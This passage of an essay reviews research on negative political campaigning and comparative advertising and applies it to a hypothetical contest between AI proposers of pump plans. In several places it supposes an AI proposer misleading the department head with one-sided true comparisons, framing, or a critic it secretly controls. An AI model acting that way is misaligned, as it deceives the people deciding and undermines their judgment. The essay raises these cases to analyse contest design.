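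The 3.7-point gain comes from comparing only 36 precincts. Its standard error is 1.8, so it just misses significance at the 5% level in a conventional two-sided test. Adjusting for the precincts' earlier voting and other characteristics shrinks the estimate to 2.7 points but makes it more precise. When the researchers reshuffled the precincts 1,000 times by computer, a gain this large appeared by chance only about 3% of the time. So the spillover is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The other two results are weaker than they may sound, because with so few precincts the experiment could easily have missed a backlash of 2 or 3 points.

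The estimated losses of Galdi and Lamberti add up to 1.2 points, a third of what the uninvolved candidate gained. Even if every estimate is accurate, most of the gain has to come from somewhere else.

The attack was fairly mild too. Lamberti had to approve the wording, and in a survey after the election, only 35% of voters in the attacked precincts thought he had run a negative campaign, compared with 23% in the precincts that got the positive message.

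In the voting model, the gain comes from a fall in both the target's and the attacker's standing. Strategic voting, in which people support a candidate who can win instead of the one they like best, could also explain it. Lamberti finished a distant third and missed the runoff, so a voter whom his volunteers had turned against Galdi might have still liked Lamberti but chosen the challenger with a better chance. Galasso and colleagues say they can't rule out strategic voting or ideology from the election results.

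### An election in a town that doesn't exist

Their second test removed both complications. They asked 2,971 Italians to imagine that they had just moved to Castelgufo, a fictitious town about to elect a mayor. The incumbent, Baldi, faced two challengers, Landi and Vanni. All three were married men in their forties from local lists with no national party. Respondents read that polls gave the candidates similar chances of winning, so they had no reason to vote strategically.

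Professional actors played the candidates in short videos. Baldi and Vanni always presented their own plans. Landi either did the same, blamed Baldi for the town's problems in a neutral tone, or blamed Baldi while shouting and pounding the table. About half the respondents saw a version without Vanni.

| Share of the vote (%) | Landi promotes himself | Landi attacks, neutral tone | Landi attacks, aggressive tone |
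|---|---|---|---|
| **Three candidates** | | | |
| Landi, the attacker | 29.4 | 17.0 | 14.9 |
| Baldi, the target | 34.7 | 30.0 | 30.7 |
| Vanni, uninvolved | 35.9 | 53.0 | 54.4 |
| **Two candidates** | | | |
| Landi, the attacker | 54 | 46 | 32.5 |
| Baldi, the target | 46 | 54 | 67.5 |

With three candidates, Landi's neutral attack on Baldi raised the share of the third candidate, Vanni, by 17.1 points. Landi lost 12.4 points and Baldi lost 4.7, though Baldi's loss was not statistically significant. Most of Vanni's gain therefore came from the backlash against Landi rather than from damage to Baldi. With two candidates, the attack helped Baldi, because respondents could not abstain and those who disliked Landi's behavior had to choose Baldi.

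The respondents' other answers are consistent with this. In the three-candidate race, the share who thought Landi would run a successful administration fell from 34% to 19% after the neutral attack, and the share who considered him politically extreme rose from 9% to about 21%.

So a third option can benefit from an attack even when nobody votes strategically. But a real candidate could almost certainly expect less than 17 points. As in the jury-duty experiment, respondents in Castelgufo knew almost nothing about the candidates beyond one video each. The attack also replaced Landi's own program, so respondents who saw it never heard what he would do as mayor. Some of his 12-point loss may have come from offering no program rather than from attacking. A proposer that can submit both a full plan and an objection would not have to give up one for the other.

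### Painkillers

Companies face the same problem, but researchers can measure how much they spend on attacks. *Push-Me Pull-You* (Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2015) studies American television ads for over-the-counter painkillers, whose makers have also fought over such ads in court. The figures here are from this working paper, and the journal version appeared in 2016.

One of the researchers, Jura Liaukonyte, watched more than 4,000 commercials from 2001 to 2005 and recorded which brands each one compared its product with. The team combined this with monthly spending and sales for six national brands: Tylenol, Advil, Aleve, Excedrin, Bayer and Motrin. The brands spent about $483 million on comparative ads, and two-thirds of that went to ads against Tylenol, the market leader. Advil spent $182 million on comparisons and $92 million on promoting itself.

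The researchers inferred the damage from the companies' own decisions and did not observe customers switching brands. They assumed that each company sets its prices and advertising to earn as much as possible, which means it buys each kind of ad until one more dollar spent on it brings in exactly one dollar of profit.

A comparative ad improves the image of the advertiser's brand and damages the rival's. The researchers estimated, from how brands' ad spending moved with their sales and with each other's ads, that a dollar of comparative advertising does as much for a brand's own image as about 60 cents of self-promotion. The other 40 cents of the return must therefore come from damaging the rival. But the attacker gets only some of the customers who leave the rival, because others choose a third brand or stop buying painkillers. If it gets one in five, and the two companies earn the same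 profit per customer, the rival has to lose $2 (0.40/0.20) for the attacker to gain 40 cents.

The estimates for particular pairs of brands follow the same logic, with different switching rates and market shares.

| One more dollar of comparative ads | Target's lost profit | Gains to other brands |
|---|---|---|
| Aleve against Tylenol | $2.11 | Advil $0.33 |
| Advil against Tylenol | $1.91 | Bayer $0.09 |
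| Advil against Aleve | $5.24 | Motrin $0.48, Tylenol $0.37 |
| Tylenol against Aleve | $3.60 | Advil $0.11 (not significant) |

In every row, the attacker earns $1, which just covers the cost of the ad. When Aleve spends another dollar on ads attacking Tylenol, Tylenol loses $2.11 and Advil gains 33 cents without spending anything. When Advil spends another dollar on ordinary ads promoting itself, Tylenol loses about 5 cents.

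Some of these numbers are imprecise. The 90% interval for Aleve's attack on Tylenol is $1.33 to $2.45, but for Advil's attack on Aleve it is $2.29 to $7.34. The last column is incomplete because the researchers could estimate the gains to other brands only where there were enough attacks in the right directions.

A deeper problem is that the method assumes attacks are profitable. If advertising executives overrate attacks, as Lau and colleagues suspect political consultants do, the calculation will count their mistake as evidence of damage to the target. The painkiller study is therefore better evidence about how an attack's effects are divided among companies than about whether attacking is a good idea.

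Anderson and colleagues also simulated a ban on comparative ads. Prices and sales barely changed, total advertising fell, and profits rose for every brand. Tylenol, which would need to defend itself less, earned nearly $2 million more a month. This makes comparative advertising look like an arms race that the companies would be glad to end. However, the simulation counts only profits and leaves out the value of anything buyers learn from a comparison.

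### Why more rivals can mean fewer attacks

These spillovers are the reason Polborn and Yi expected too few attacks in races with three or more candidates, and a small calculation shows how quickly they can make attacking unprofitable. Say that an attack costs the target T supporters and costs the attacker b supporters through backlash. Suppose also that the target's former supporters divide evenly among all the other contestants, which is kinder to the attacker than the voting model was. With n contestants, the attack pays only if

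T / (n − 1) > b.

With the earlier figures, T = 12 and b = 4, the attacker gains 8 supporters when there are two contestants and 2 when there are three. It breaks even with four and loses 1 supporter with five.

*Negative Advertising and Political Competition* (Gandhi, Iorio and Urban, 2015) uses this reasoning to explain why attacks are so common in the United States, where most elections are between two candidates. Galasso and colleagues report that the paper found fewer negative ads in non-presidential primaries with more than two candidates than in those with only two. They also cite evidence that campaigns tend to be less negative in multiparty systems.

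The painkiller market had six national brands, though, and Advil and Aleve still attacked Tylenol in all 58 months that the researchers studied. The attacks were worthwhile even though other brands shared the benefits, because Tylenol had so many customers to lose and Advil and Aleve were large enough to attract a useful share of them. So having many rivals does not necessarily stop attacks, and it may concentrate them on the front-runner.

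In the pump contest, the calculation depends on whether A loses anything by attacking. Voters in Castelgufo punished Landi for attacking, and Aleve had to buy airtime, but an AI proposer can write an objection with almost no effort. If the department head doesn't hold objections against the proposers who make them, b is zero and A gains by attacking however many rivals there are. If the head does, or allows each proposer only one objection, adding proposers should reduce the number of attacks. But it would discourage true objections as well as false ones, since C benefits from A's objection whether or not it is true.

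A candidate can also try to avoid the backlash by letting someone else attack. American candidates increasingly leave this to outside groups, which the Supreme Court freed from restrictions on campaign advertising in 2010. Galasso and colleagues cite research showing that attacks by such groups cause less backlash, and Coppock and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the groups' ads and the candidates' own. Alternatively, one candidate could attack the front-runner in exchange for a promise that the candidate who benefits will reward the attacker after winning, perhaps with the vice presidency. Galasso and colleagues think such promises would be hard to enforce. Leaving the attack to a supposedly independent group requires less trust, as long as voters don't connect the group with the candidate. A city that brings in a separate critic would therefore need to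 know whether any proposer controls that critic.

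## What voters and buyers learn from attacks and comparisons

Support figures don't measure whether an attack left people better informed, so researchers have also studied what attacks contain and what audiences learn from them. They have seldom tested whether audiences then make better choices.

### Geer's defense of attack ads

The best-known argument that attacks inform people is in John Geer's book *In Defense of Negativity* (2006). Geer assumes that all political ads exaggerate, including positive ones. He argues that voters can't expect candidates to discuss their own weaknesses fairly, so opponents have to do it. Polborn and Yi reached a similar conclusion from a model, while Geer examined the television ads presidential candidates aired from 1960 to 2004.

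Geer counted individual appeals, as Allen and Stevens (2015) note, whereas some other researchers classify each ad as a whole. If a candidate spends 20 seconds of an ad on his own tax plan and 10 criticizing his opponent's, Geer would count both parts, but a researcher who classifies whole ads has to pick one label.

Geer gives his main results in an opinion piece on Vanderbilt University's website, *Those negative ads are a positive thing* (2008). He found that negative ads are more likely than positive ones to discuss issues, to be specific about them, to contain facts and to address the important issues of the day. By his count in *Fanning the Flames* (2010), attacks grew from about 20% of the content of presidential ads in the 1970s to more than 60% in 2008. Personal attacks stayed flat over about 40 years, so most of the growth came from disagreements about policy.

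Geer's explanation is that an attack needs evidence to work. In 2008 Barack Obama could praise his own economic plans in vague terms, but to attack John McCain's he had to show how a particular policy would lead to a downturn. He couldn't call McCain too inexperienced to command the armed forces, because voters knew otherwise. Geer also told an audience at the University of Minnesota that opposition researchers usually verify an attack ad's claims before it runs, according to Minnesota Daily's *Prof says negative ads keep truth campaigns even when truth hurts*. Joanne Miller, a political scientist there, added that positive ads are checked less thoroughly.

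In *John Geer's Attack Ad Hall of Fame*, Geer calls a 1964 commercial about Barry Goldwater's plans for Social Security, the US public pension system, one of the most informative attacks. He counts seven specific pieces of evidence in it. He calls a 1984 commercial for Ronald Reagan about a bear in the woods the least informative. That commercial never explains who the bear is.

### What the count leaves out

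An ad can score well on all of this and still mislead. Geer's favorite is the 1988 commercial that showed Dukakis riding in a tank while a narrator listed defense programs he opposed. Geer argues that the public needed this information because Dukakis's ads made him look like a bigger supporter of defense than Bush. But he points out that the grinding gears on the soundtrack came from an 18-wheeled truck. Tanks don't have gears that grind. The noise suggested that Dukakis couldn't even run a tank, but a count of the ad's factual claims wouldn't include it.

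Omissions are probably a bigger problem than sound effects. *Candidate Attacks and Voter Aversion* (Sides, Grossmann and colleagues, 2003) transcribes an ad from the 1998 race for governor of California, in which Gray Davis attacked Dan Lungren's record on education. Davis listed Lungren's votes in Congress against Head Start (a federal preschool program), student loans and school lunches, cited a newspaper, and added that a teachers' union had rated Lungren zero for six straight years. The attack was specific, documented and about an important issue, but it left out what else was in the bills Lungren voted against. *In politics negativity can be positive* (Geer and Goldstein, 2008) defends negativity as an asset to democracy but concedes that many negative ads "unfairly, even scurrilously, isolate candidates' votes or statements".

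Self-praise is also a low standard for judging attacks. Voters could learn very little from an attack even if it contained more facts than a commercial about a candidate's love of country.

*A Meta-Analysis of Political Advertising* (Benoit, Leshner and Chattopadhyay, 2007) pooled 13 sets of data on 4,873 people and found a correlation of .21 (a d of about .43) between political ads of all kinds and knowledge of the candidates' positions. The 13 results differ far more than chance would allow, so the average is a rough guide at best. Students learned more than other people did, with a correlation of .37 against .20.

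People seem to learn from political ads. It is harder to show that attacks teach them more, since Lau and colleagues found that negative campaigns had an advantage of only .07 in knowledge, though the advantage in memory for the ad itself was much larger. Geer may well be right that attack ads contain more facts, but voters mostly don't learn the extra ones.

### Voters and researchers disagree about what is negative

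According to *Rethinking the Concept of Negativity*, many citizens consider a message negative when they find it unfair, not whenever it criticizes an opponent. A voter who finds the attack on Goldwater fair and useful might not consider it negative campaigning.

Sigelman and Kugler (2003) compared people's impressions of the 1998 governor's races in California, Illinois and Georgia with newspaper coverage and a sample of five ads per candidate. The impressions came from surveys of about 400 people in each state. People in the same state disagreed about how negative the campaign was, and their views did not match the researchers' classification. Sigelman and Kugler argued that such disagreements help explain why research on negative campaigning is so inconclusive. Respondents' impressions varied with party, loyalty to a candidate and political knowledge, according to the summary *Why is research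 on the effects of negative campaigning so inconclusive* on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes. Better-informed people tended to perceive more negativity.

Five ads per candidate is a small sample of a campaign, which might partly explain a poor match. Sides and colleagues had better data for California. They matched 2,902 interviews in the San Francisco area, conducted at a rate of a few dozen a day, with records of 3,609 airings of the candidates' commercials. They still found that voters did not necessarily notice changes in tone as they happened.

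A study summarized by The Journalist's Resource gives a more favorable picture of voters. It found that their impressions of negativity respond to what campaigns do, not just to which candidate they prefer. It also found that voters judge an ad's tone separately from its usefulness, since the volume of attacks was unrelated to whether people thought the candidates were providing useful information.

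This last result is weak evidence against Geer. If attacks are as useful as he believes, voters who saw more of them should have felt better informed. But people can learn a fact without feeling informed, and they can feel informed after seeing a misleading ad.

The disagreement about words also affects some of the earlier evidence. Only a minority of voters in the attacked precincts of Cava de' Tirreni thought Lamberti's campaign was negative. This may mean few people heard the attack, or many heard it and thought it was fair. If the city asked its department head whether A had been negative about B, the answer would be ambiguous in the same way. The city could avoid this by asking separately whether A criticized B, whether the criticism was fair and whether it was useful.

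### Whether a correction works

Bush's attacks on Dukakis prompted American newspapers to start checking campaign ads. In January 1990 David Broder, an influential political reporter, urged his colleagues to compare ads with the evidence and to say plainly when a candidate was lying or distorting the facts. By 1992 the major newspaper in every state had some form of "ad watch", as Geer recounts.

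In *Can the Press Monitor Campaign Advertising?* (1996), Ansolabehere and Iyengar reported early experiments in which television ad watches increased support for the candidate whose ad the journalists had criticized. One plausible reason is that the reports repeated the ad's message to viewers.

Later studies give more reason to think that fact-checks can correct beliefs. Fridkin, Kenney and Wintersieck's *Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire* (2015) found that fact-checks changed how accurate and useful people considered negative ads, and that a check disputing an ad had more influence than one confirming it. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues' *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020) tested corrections of false claims that Donald Trump made in the 2016 campaign. The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but did not change their opinion of him.

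The department head might do better than those voters. Trump's supporters had many reasons to support him that were unrelated to the claims tested. If A's objection is the head's main reason for rejecting B, correcting it should matter more. But that is a guess, and research on product advertising gives some reason to doubt it. Disclaimers often have little effect, and people tend to believe a claim more than its contradiction.

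A public correction also spreads the attack. The Swift Boat commercials against John Kerry ran in only three states in 2004, and Geer estimates that about a million people saw them there. By September, 80% of Americans had heard something about them, mostly from the press. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* together published 344 stories on the subject. Several campaign consultants told Geer that they now make attack ads mainly to get news coverage, which positive ads rarely attract.

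The city can avoid that problem because it controls who hears what. An engineer could check A's objection before the department head reads it and discard it if it is false, leaving nothing to correct. Newspapers can't do this with a commercial that has already aired.

### More attention, less belief

Marketing researchers have run similar tests on comparative advertising, usually by showing people an ad with or without a comparison. In 1997, Dhruv Grewal and colleagues pooled dozens of these tests in *Comparative versus Noncomparative Advertising*. Comparative ads got more attention, made people more aware of the brand and its message, and increased their intention to buy. But people found the source less believable and liked the ads less. The results also depended on the market positions of the two brands, the content of the message and whether the advertiser did something to make the claim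 more credible.

Many ads fail simply because nobody notices them, so an ad that people notice and half believe can still sell more than one they ignore. This may explain why people would buy more from a source they believe less.

The effects of comparisons reported in 1997 may be smaller than they looked. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) warn that pooled results mislead unless researchers correct for biases in the literature, and their corrections produce a lower estimate of how well advertising works in general. Their estimate is for advertising overall, so it doesn't overturn the 1997 findings.

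A Spanish experiment suggests why people find comparative ads less believable. In *Modelling consumer response to differing levels of comparative advertising*, del Barrio-García and Luque-Martínez (2003) tested ads with different intensities of comparison on 720 consumers in four parts of Spain. The more intense the comparison, the less believable people found the ad and the more counterarguments they thought of. Those counterarguments made them like the brand less and reduced their intention to buy it. Lesser-known brands still benefited, because the comparison drew attention to them and increased people's intention to buy.

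That pattern did not hold in a Chilean experiment, *Comparative advertising effectiveness in Latin America*, which tested ads with no comparison, an indirect one or a direct one. Neither kind of comparison did better than none, and it made no difference whether the sponsor was the market leader. The researchers suspected that Chileans distrusted the comparative ads because such ads were new to them. In the United States, where comparisons are familiar, Fred Beard tested print ads that compared Chevrolet's car maintenance service with Ford's. He concluded that companies should avoid comparisons if being believed is critical, according to the Advertising Research Foundation's *The Effectiveness of Comparative Versus Non-Comparative Advertising* (2015).

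A reader who comes up with more counterarguments to every comparison will reject more true claims too, so this skepticism shouldn't be treated as protection against false ones. In the earlier calculation, doubting A's objection is sensible to the extent that A also objects to sound plans, and counting counterarguments doesn't show whether people can tell when such doubt is warranted.

Comparisons can also change what people remember. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drug advertising, ran two experiments with fictitious drug ads. In the first, 1,934 people with osteoarthritis saw an ad that either made no comparison or compared how well two drugs worked. According to the trade magazine MM+M, the comparisons overall altered what people perceived and recalled about the drugs' benefits or risks. This is a concern for regulators because a patient who hears that one drug works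 better may pay less attention to its side effects.

### What painkiller ads contain

The closest parallel to Geer's count comes from the American painkiller commercials that supplied the data for the earlier study of attacks on Tylenol. In Anderson, Ciliberto and Liaukonyte (2012), *Information Content of Advertising*, the researchers recorded every product attribute that each commercial mentioned, such as "fast", "strong" or "gentle on stomach". They found 30 different attributes and treated the number in an ad as a measure of its information. (The journal version appeared in 2013.)

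They reason that a commercial has limited time, so each attribute it mentions takes seconds away from music, smiling actors and other means of persuasion. A company mentions another attribute only if doing so is worth more than the persuasion it displaces. Comparative ads should devote more of their time to information, partly because naming a competitor reminds viewers that the competitor exists, which makes the rest of the ad less persuasive.

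The commercials fit this prediction. Aleve made comparisons in 90% of its advertising and mentioned an average of 3.8 attributes per ad, weighted by spending. Advil made comparisons in 74% and mentioned 3.6 attributes. Tylenol made them in 28% and mentioned 2.5.

These brands also differ in other ways, so the researchers used a statistical model to hold quality and sales constant. A company probably decides whether to compare and how much to say at the same time. The researchers corrected for this using changes in the prices of generic painkillers, which should affect a brand's advertising strategy but not the hidden quality of its product. After the correction, they estimated that a comparison moves an ad up by 0.968 standard deviations on the model's underlying scale. If a self-promotional ad had a 50% chance of mentioning at least three attributes, a comparison would raise that chance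 to about 83%, the share of a normal distribution that lies below 0.968. Without the correction, the chance would rise to 68%.

Brands facing strong generic competitors gave less information, presumably because a generic has the same active ingredient and benefits from anything good the brand reports about that ingredient. A similar spillover discourages A from doing work that benefits C.

But counting attributes has the same weakness as counting facts in political ads. "Fast" and "strong" count as two attributes, even though the viewer doesn't learn how fast or how strong the product is. Anderson and colleagues say they don't address how valuable the information is to consumers.

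| Brand | Patients needed for one to benefit | Stomach risk | Heart risk | Speed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advil | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.44 | **1** |
| Aleve | **2.3** | 9.1 | 1.44 | 3 |
| Bayer | 4.0 | 3.1 | **1.07** | 4 |
| Tylenol | 3.8 | **1.0** | 1.35 | 2 |

Lower numbers are better in every column, and each of the four brands is best in at least one. Aleve can truthfully advertise that it is stronger than Tylenol, and Tylenol can truthfully reply that it is gentler on the stomach. Someone who sees only Aleve's ad learns that it relieves pain better but not that its stomach risk is nine times as high as Tylenol's.

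Competitors may not supply all the information that buyers lack. At the end of 2004, the Food and Drug Administration announced a clinical study indicating that Aleve's active ingredient might increase the risk of heart attack or stroke. Aleve's sales fell by more than half within about a month. Bayer had a reason to raise the subject earlier, but Advil had little to gain from doing so because its heart risk in the table is identical to Aleve's.

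### How a true comparison misleads

Proposer A can do the same with pumps. Suppose A's pumps cost $4 million to buy and $0.9 million a year to run, while B's cost $5 million to buy and $0.6 million a year to run. A writes that B's pumps cost $1 million more than its own. This is true of the purchase price, but over 20 years, buying and running A's pumps costs $22 million, compared with $17 million for B's.

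The department head wrongly generalizes from the price A mentioned to the total cost. Cornelia Pechmann studied this kind of error in 1996, in *Do Consumers Overgeneralize One-Sided Comparative Price Claims, and Are More Stringent Regulations Needed?* A price claim is one-sided if the advertiser names only the items on which it is cheaper. Andrews, Netemeyer and Burton (1998) raise a similar concern about food advertising in *Consumer Generalization of Nutrient Content Claims in Advertising*. They point out that a shopper can check a claim on a package against the nutrition panel, but the panel often isn't there when people see an ad.

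Paying attention doesn't necessarily keep people from being misled. In *Consumer Involvement and Deception Implied Advertising Claims*, Johar tested incomplete comparisons, which leave the audience to work out part of the claim. Highly involved readers tended to fill the gap with an invalid inference. Less involved readers instead missed inconspicuous qualifications. A conscientious department head might therefore read A's fine print carefully and still infer too much from "costs more".

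Part of the problem is who chooses the comparison. Suppose two plans, A and B, differ on five equally important features. Each feature is equally likely to favor either plan, and the better plan is the one favored on at least three. Before hearing anything, the head gives A a 50% chance of being better.

Now a neutral engineer picks one feature at random and reports that A wins on it. A needs at least two of the other four, which happens in 11 of 16 equally likely cases, so the head should raise the estimate to 69%.

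If A picks the feature, the head learns almost nothing from the same true report. The five features can turn out in 32 ways. A has at least one win to report in 31 of them and is the better plan in 16, so when A reports a win, the chance that it is the better plan is 16/31, or about 52%. A head who treats A's choice as if it were the engineer's will be 17 percentage points too confident.

If B answers with one feature on which it wins, the head has heard two true statements but is no closer to knowing which plan is better. Each proposer wins on at least one feature in 30 of the 32 cases, and A is better in 15 of those, so the estimate that A is better goes back to 50%. If each proposer may list every feature on which it wins, the two lists together give the complete score.

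That remedy assumes that the head adds up the lists correctly. Stanford GSB's *Asking Consumers to Compare May Have Unintended Results* describes research by Itamar Simonson and others, which found that comparing options can itself change how people weigh them. People tend to put more weight on an option's relative disadvantages than on its advantages. A could exploit this by describing each of its advantages as a fault in B's plan. "B's pumps cost $1 million more" may hurt B more than "ours cost $1 million less" helps A, although both report the same fact.

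The city could instead publish a list of features before it sees any plans and require every proposer to report on all of them. A would then have to report its running costs along with its purchase price, and the head could compare the totals. But the list would help only with features somebody thought to include.

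## Whether attacks lower trust in every option

A department head who reads too much into one of A's comparisons may still choose a decent plan. The city would be worse off if the three proposers attacked one another until the head rejected every plan and kept the old pumps. Critics of negative campaigning fear a similar outcome in elections, where voters who hear two candidates attack each other might give up on both and stay home.

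### The newscast experiments

The best-known evidence for this fear comes from Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues (1994), in *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?* Two real campaign ads usually differ in their pictures and music as well as their tone, so the researchers used positive and negative versions that were otherwise alike. They placed the ads in the commercial breaks of a 15-minute tape of a local newscast, according to McElroy (1996), in *Negative ads turns voters away from polls, study says*. The experiments in the 1994 paper had 1,655 participants, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Negative Ads Really Hurt?*

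The share of viewers who intended to vote was about 5 percentage points lower after the negative version than after the positive one. Viewers of the negative version also had less confidence that officials and elections respond to people like them. But in an excerpt from *Going Negative*, Ansolabehere and Iyengar (1996) report that positive ads can make people more willing to vote. Some of the 5 points may therefore be a gain from the positive ad rather than a loss from the attack.

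The researchers then looked for the same pattern in the 34 US Senate races of 1992. They classified a race as negative if both candidates relied heavily on attacks, positive if both largely avoided them, and mixed otherwise. Turnout averaged 57% of the voting-age population in the positive races and 49.7% in the negative ones. After they adjusted for other factors, the gap was 4.5 points, close to what they had found in the experiments. They estimated that 6.4 million more people would have voted if every Senate campaign had been positive.

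### The dispute over turnout

In a working paper, *Negative Campaign Advertising*, Wattenberg and Brians (1996) compared the Senate data with the official returns and found many errors. In Ohio, for example, the original data put roll-off, the share of presidential voters who skipped the Senate race, at 9.4%, while the official figure was 2.8%. The original researchers had apparently left out minor candidates, who won 6.9% of Ohio's Senate vote. They had also excluded absentee ballots, reasoning that those voters had decided before the last burst of advertising, but had not mentioned the exclusion in the article or the book.

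| 1992 Senate races | Turnout, original data | Turnout, official returns | Roll-off, original data | Roll-off, official returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 57.0% | 58.9% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Mixed | 52.4% | 50.3% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Negative | 49.7% | 51.8% | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The corrections reduce the difference in roll-off between positive and negative races from 2.7 points to 0.8. But they only reduce the difference in turnout from 7.3 points to 7.1, so the bad data can't explain the turnout gap.

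A better explanation is that the states differed in other ways. Wattenberg and Brians point out that turnout was highest in states that let people register on election day or did not require registration, and lowest in the former Confederacy. None of the 12 states with positive races had belonged to the Confederacy, while six of the other 21 had. Once Wattenberg and Brians adjusted for these differences, the effect of tone was no longer statistically significant. The Senate races are therefore weak support for the experiments, though a sample of only 33 states can't show that tone has no effect.

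Wattenberg and Brians also used a 1992 national survey that asked people what they remembered about the presidential ads. Reported turnout was 84% among those who recalled a specific attack ad, 82% among those who complained that there was too much negative advertising, and 76% among those who made no such complaint. The differences were largest among people who usually vote less. For example, among respondents without a high school diploma, 61% of those who had commented on negative ads reported voting, compared with 45% of those who had not.

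In their reply, *Replicating Experiments Using Aggregate and Survey Data*, Ansolabehere, Iyengar and Simon (1999) objected that people who follow politics are more likely both to remember an ad and to vote, so these differences may have little to do with the ads. They reanalyzed the survey with instrumental variables, the kind of correction the painkiller researchers made with generic prices, and found that attack ads lowered turnout in the survey data too. They also reanalyzed the Senate races and stood by their original conclusion.

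Wattenberg and Brians had tried to address the problem by controlling for education, interest in the campaign and other characteristics. In their regression, people interviewed in September who mentioned negative ads had nearly twice the odds of voting (a coefficient of 0.646, and e^0.646 ≈ 1.9). But for people interviewed from October on, the coefficient is 0.646 − 0.570 = 0.076, which raises the odds by only 8%. The difference between the two periods is not statistically significant, but most of the apparent benefit comes from the September interviews. In the published version, Wattenberg and Brians (1999) make a weaker claim, that the survey gives no evidence that people who remembered attack ads were less likely to vote.

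To avoid relying on memory, Paul Freedman and Ken Goldstein used people's viewing habits and the campaigns' advertising decisions to estimate which ads people had seen. They found no sign that attacks depressed turnout. Arceneaux and Nickerson list this study among those that found higher turnout. They also list studies that found lower turnout and studies that found no effect.

Independent replication has been scarce. FORRT's *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1994 study, and that is the original researchers' own reply. Lau and colleagues later found an average effect near zero across dozens of turnout results, which makes a general drop of 5 points hard to believe, although opposite effects could be cancelling out in that average.

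### When an attack keeps people home

Krupnikov (2014), in *How Negativity Can Increase and Decrease Voter Turnout*, argues that timing partly explains the conflicting results. Using observational data and experiments, she shows that attacks can encourage voting at one point in a campaign and discourage it at another.

Krupnikov argues that an attack keeps a voter home only if the voter has already chosen a candidate and the attack is aimed at that candidate. Before voters choose, criticism can help them tell the candidates apart, which gives them a reason to vote. Someone who has settled on Dukakis and then hears a damaging attack on him loses that reason but may not be ready to support Bush. Krupnikov found support for these conditions in data from the 2004 presidential campaign and from elections between 1976 and 2000. The weak October result in the 1992 survey is consistent with this,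 since more people have chosen by October, but the analysis did not separate attacks on people's own candidate from attacks on the other one.

Lau and colleagues found some evidence for a different split, in which attacks encourage party supporters to vote and discourage independents, but they considered the studies too few (quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Is Negative Campaigning Demobilizing the Middle?*, 2012). In Wattenberg and Brians's survey, however, people with no leaning toward either party were more likely to report voting if they had commented on negative ads (67%) than if they had not (58%). *Who Turns Out When Campaigns Turn Negative?*, presented in April 2026, describes a survey experiment from the 2025 Virginia governor's race that was designed to test whether attacks on the other party mobilize partisans but demobilize independents.

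If Krupnikov's account applies to the pump contest, the department head should hear every objection before favoring one plan. If the head has already settled on B's plan, a late objection to it could make no plan seem worth choosing, even if C's is fine.

### Staying home and losing trust

A voter may stay home without having lost trust in anything. Ansolabehere and Iyengar offer three explanations for lower turnout, and only two involve wider distrust. An attack may discourage the target's supporters, who find it easier to drop out than to switch sides. It may also make people dislike both candidates, or make them doubt that the election is legitimate.

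The explanations have different implications for the city. If A's objection discourages only B's supporters, some of them may stop taking part, but C's supporters still trust C's plan. If the objection makes people think less of all three plans, the city could ask for better ones, but better plans won't help if people decide that the contest is rigged.

People can also distrust politics and still vote. Wattenberg and Brians cite earlier research that found political cynicism had no significant independent effect on turnout. So researchers can't use turnout figures to tell whether attacks reduce trust, or trust surveys to tell whether people will refuse to choose.

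Trust in the political system seems to fall slightly. If half of voters trusted the government before a negative campaign, the pooled effect of −.07 means about 47% would trust it afterward. In the 1992 survey, people who remembered attack ads had higher political efficacy, but that result has the same memory problem as the turnout comparison.

The evidence about trust in each option is less direct. If attacks made people distrust every candidate, a candidate who neither attacked nor was attacked should also lose support. In both of Galasso and colleagues' tests, that candidate gained support instead, just as Advil profited when Aleve attacked Tylenol. Votes and profits don't measure trust, but these gains are hard to reconcile with a large loss of trust in the uninvolved option.

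### One deceptive ad

Research on deceptive advertising gives more reason to worry about the other options. *The Defensive Consumer* (Darke and Ritchie, 2007) reports a series of studies on how people respond to an ad after an earlier one has deceived them. Its examples of deception come from real customers' complaints. One customer answered an ad for discounted computer printers and found in the store that they were refurbished. Another complained about a car advertised as "well equipped" that turned out to be a base model with only standard features.

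After an advertiser deceived them, people judged later ads more negatively, including ads from companies that had nothing to do with the deception. The distrust carried over to different regions, kinds of products and types of claims. According to Ray (2007), in *Suspicious minds*, it still affected how people judged ads they saw 24 hours later. Darke and Ritchie attribute this to what they call defensive stereotyping, in which deception makes people think of advertisers in general as dishonest and apply that stereotype to the next advertiser.

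Such distrust can be reasonable. Someone who learns that an ad was deceptive has some evidence of how common deception is, and might trust other ads a little less as a result. But Darke and Ritchie found that the distrust also hurt companies with superior products.

Later work by the same group found similar effects beyond ads alone. In *Great expectations and broken promises*, Darke, Ashworth and Main (2010) found that when a product fails to meet expectations, the resulting distrust can extend to unrelated products and companies. In experiments that Ray describes, Darke and other colleagues had 102 people buy sunglasses from a sales clerk who flattered them before the sale, after it, or not at all. The researchers concluded that shoppers tend to assume the worst about flattery even when there is no obvious motive, such as making a sale.

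This suspicion varies by source. Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* describes research by Kent Grayson and Mathew Isaac, who found that consumers consider some marketing tactics manipulative but others, such as citing third-party rankings, legitimate and informative. A department head who has stopped believing the proposers might therefore still believe an outside engineer.

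Recent research has not replaced these findings with a more precise estimate. *Advancing Theoretical Integration of Distrust* (Chen, 2025) calls distrust a systemic risk and describes the research on it as fragmented across disciplines. Penttinen, Ciuchita and Pedersen (2026) discuss "deinfluencing", in which social media personalities tell followers what not to buy. They report that practitioners blame growing distrust of influencers on consumers realizing that influencers are motivated by money. If the practitioners are right, consumers should be as suspicious of someone paid to praise a product as of someone paid to criticize one.

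Darke and Ritchie studied deceptive advertising, not attacks on rivals, so their findings may apply to any false claim a proposer makes. If A makes a false objection and the head finds out, the head may trust B and C less as well as A. The same could happen if B exaggerates its own pumps' capacity. If A truthfully exposes that exaggeration, trust in every plan may fall right after A's attack, even though B's dishonesty caused the fall. A ban on criticism would prevent this loss of trust only by keeping the head from learning that B exaggerated.

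### Fair, false and uncivil criticism

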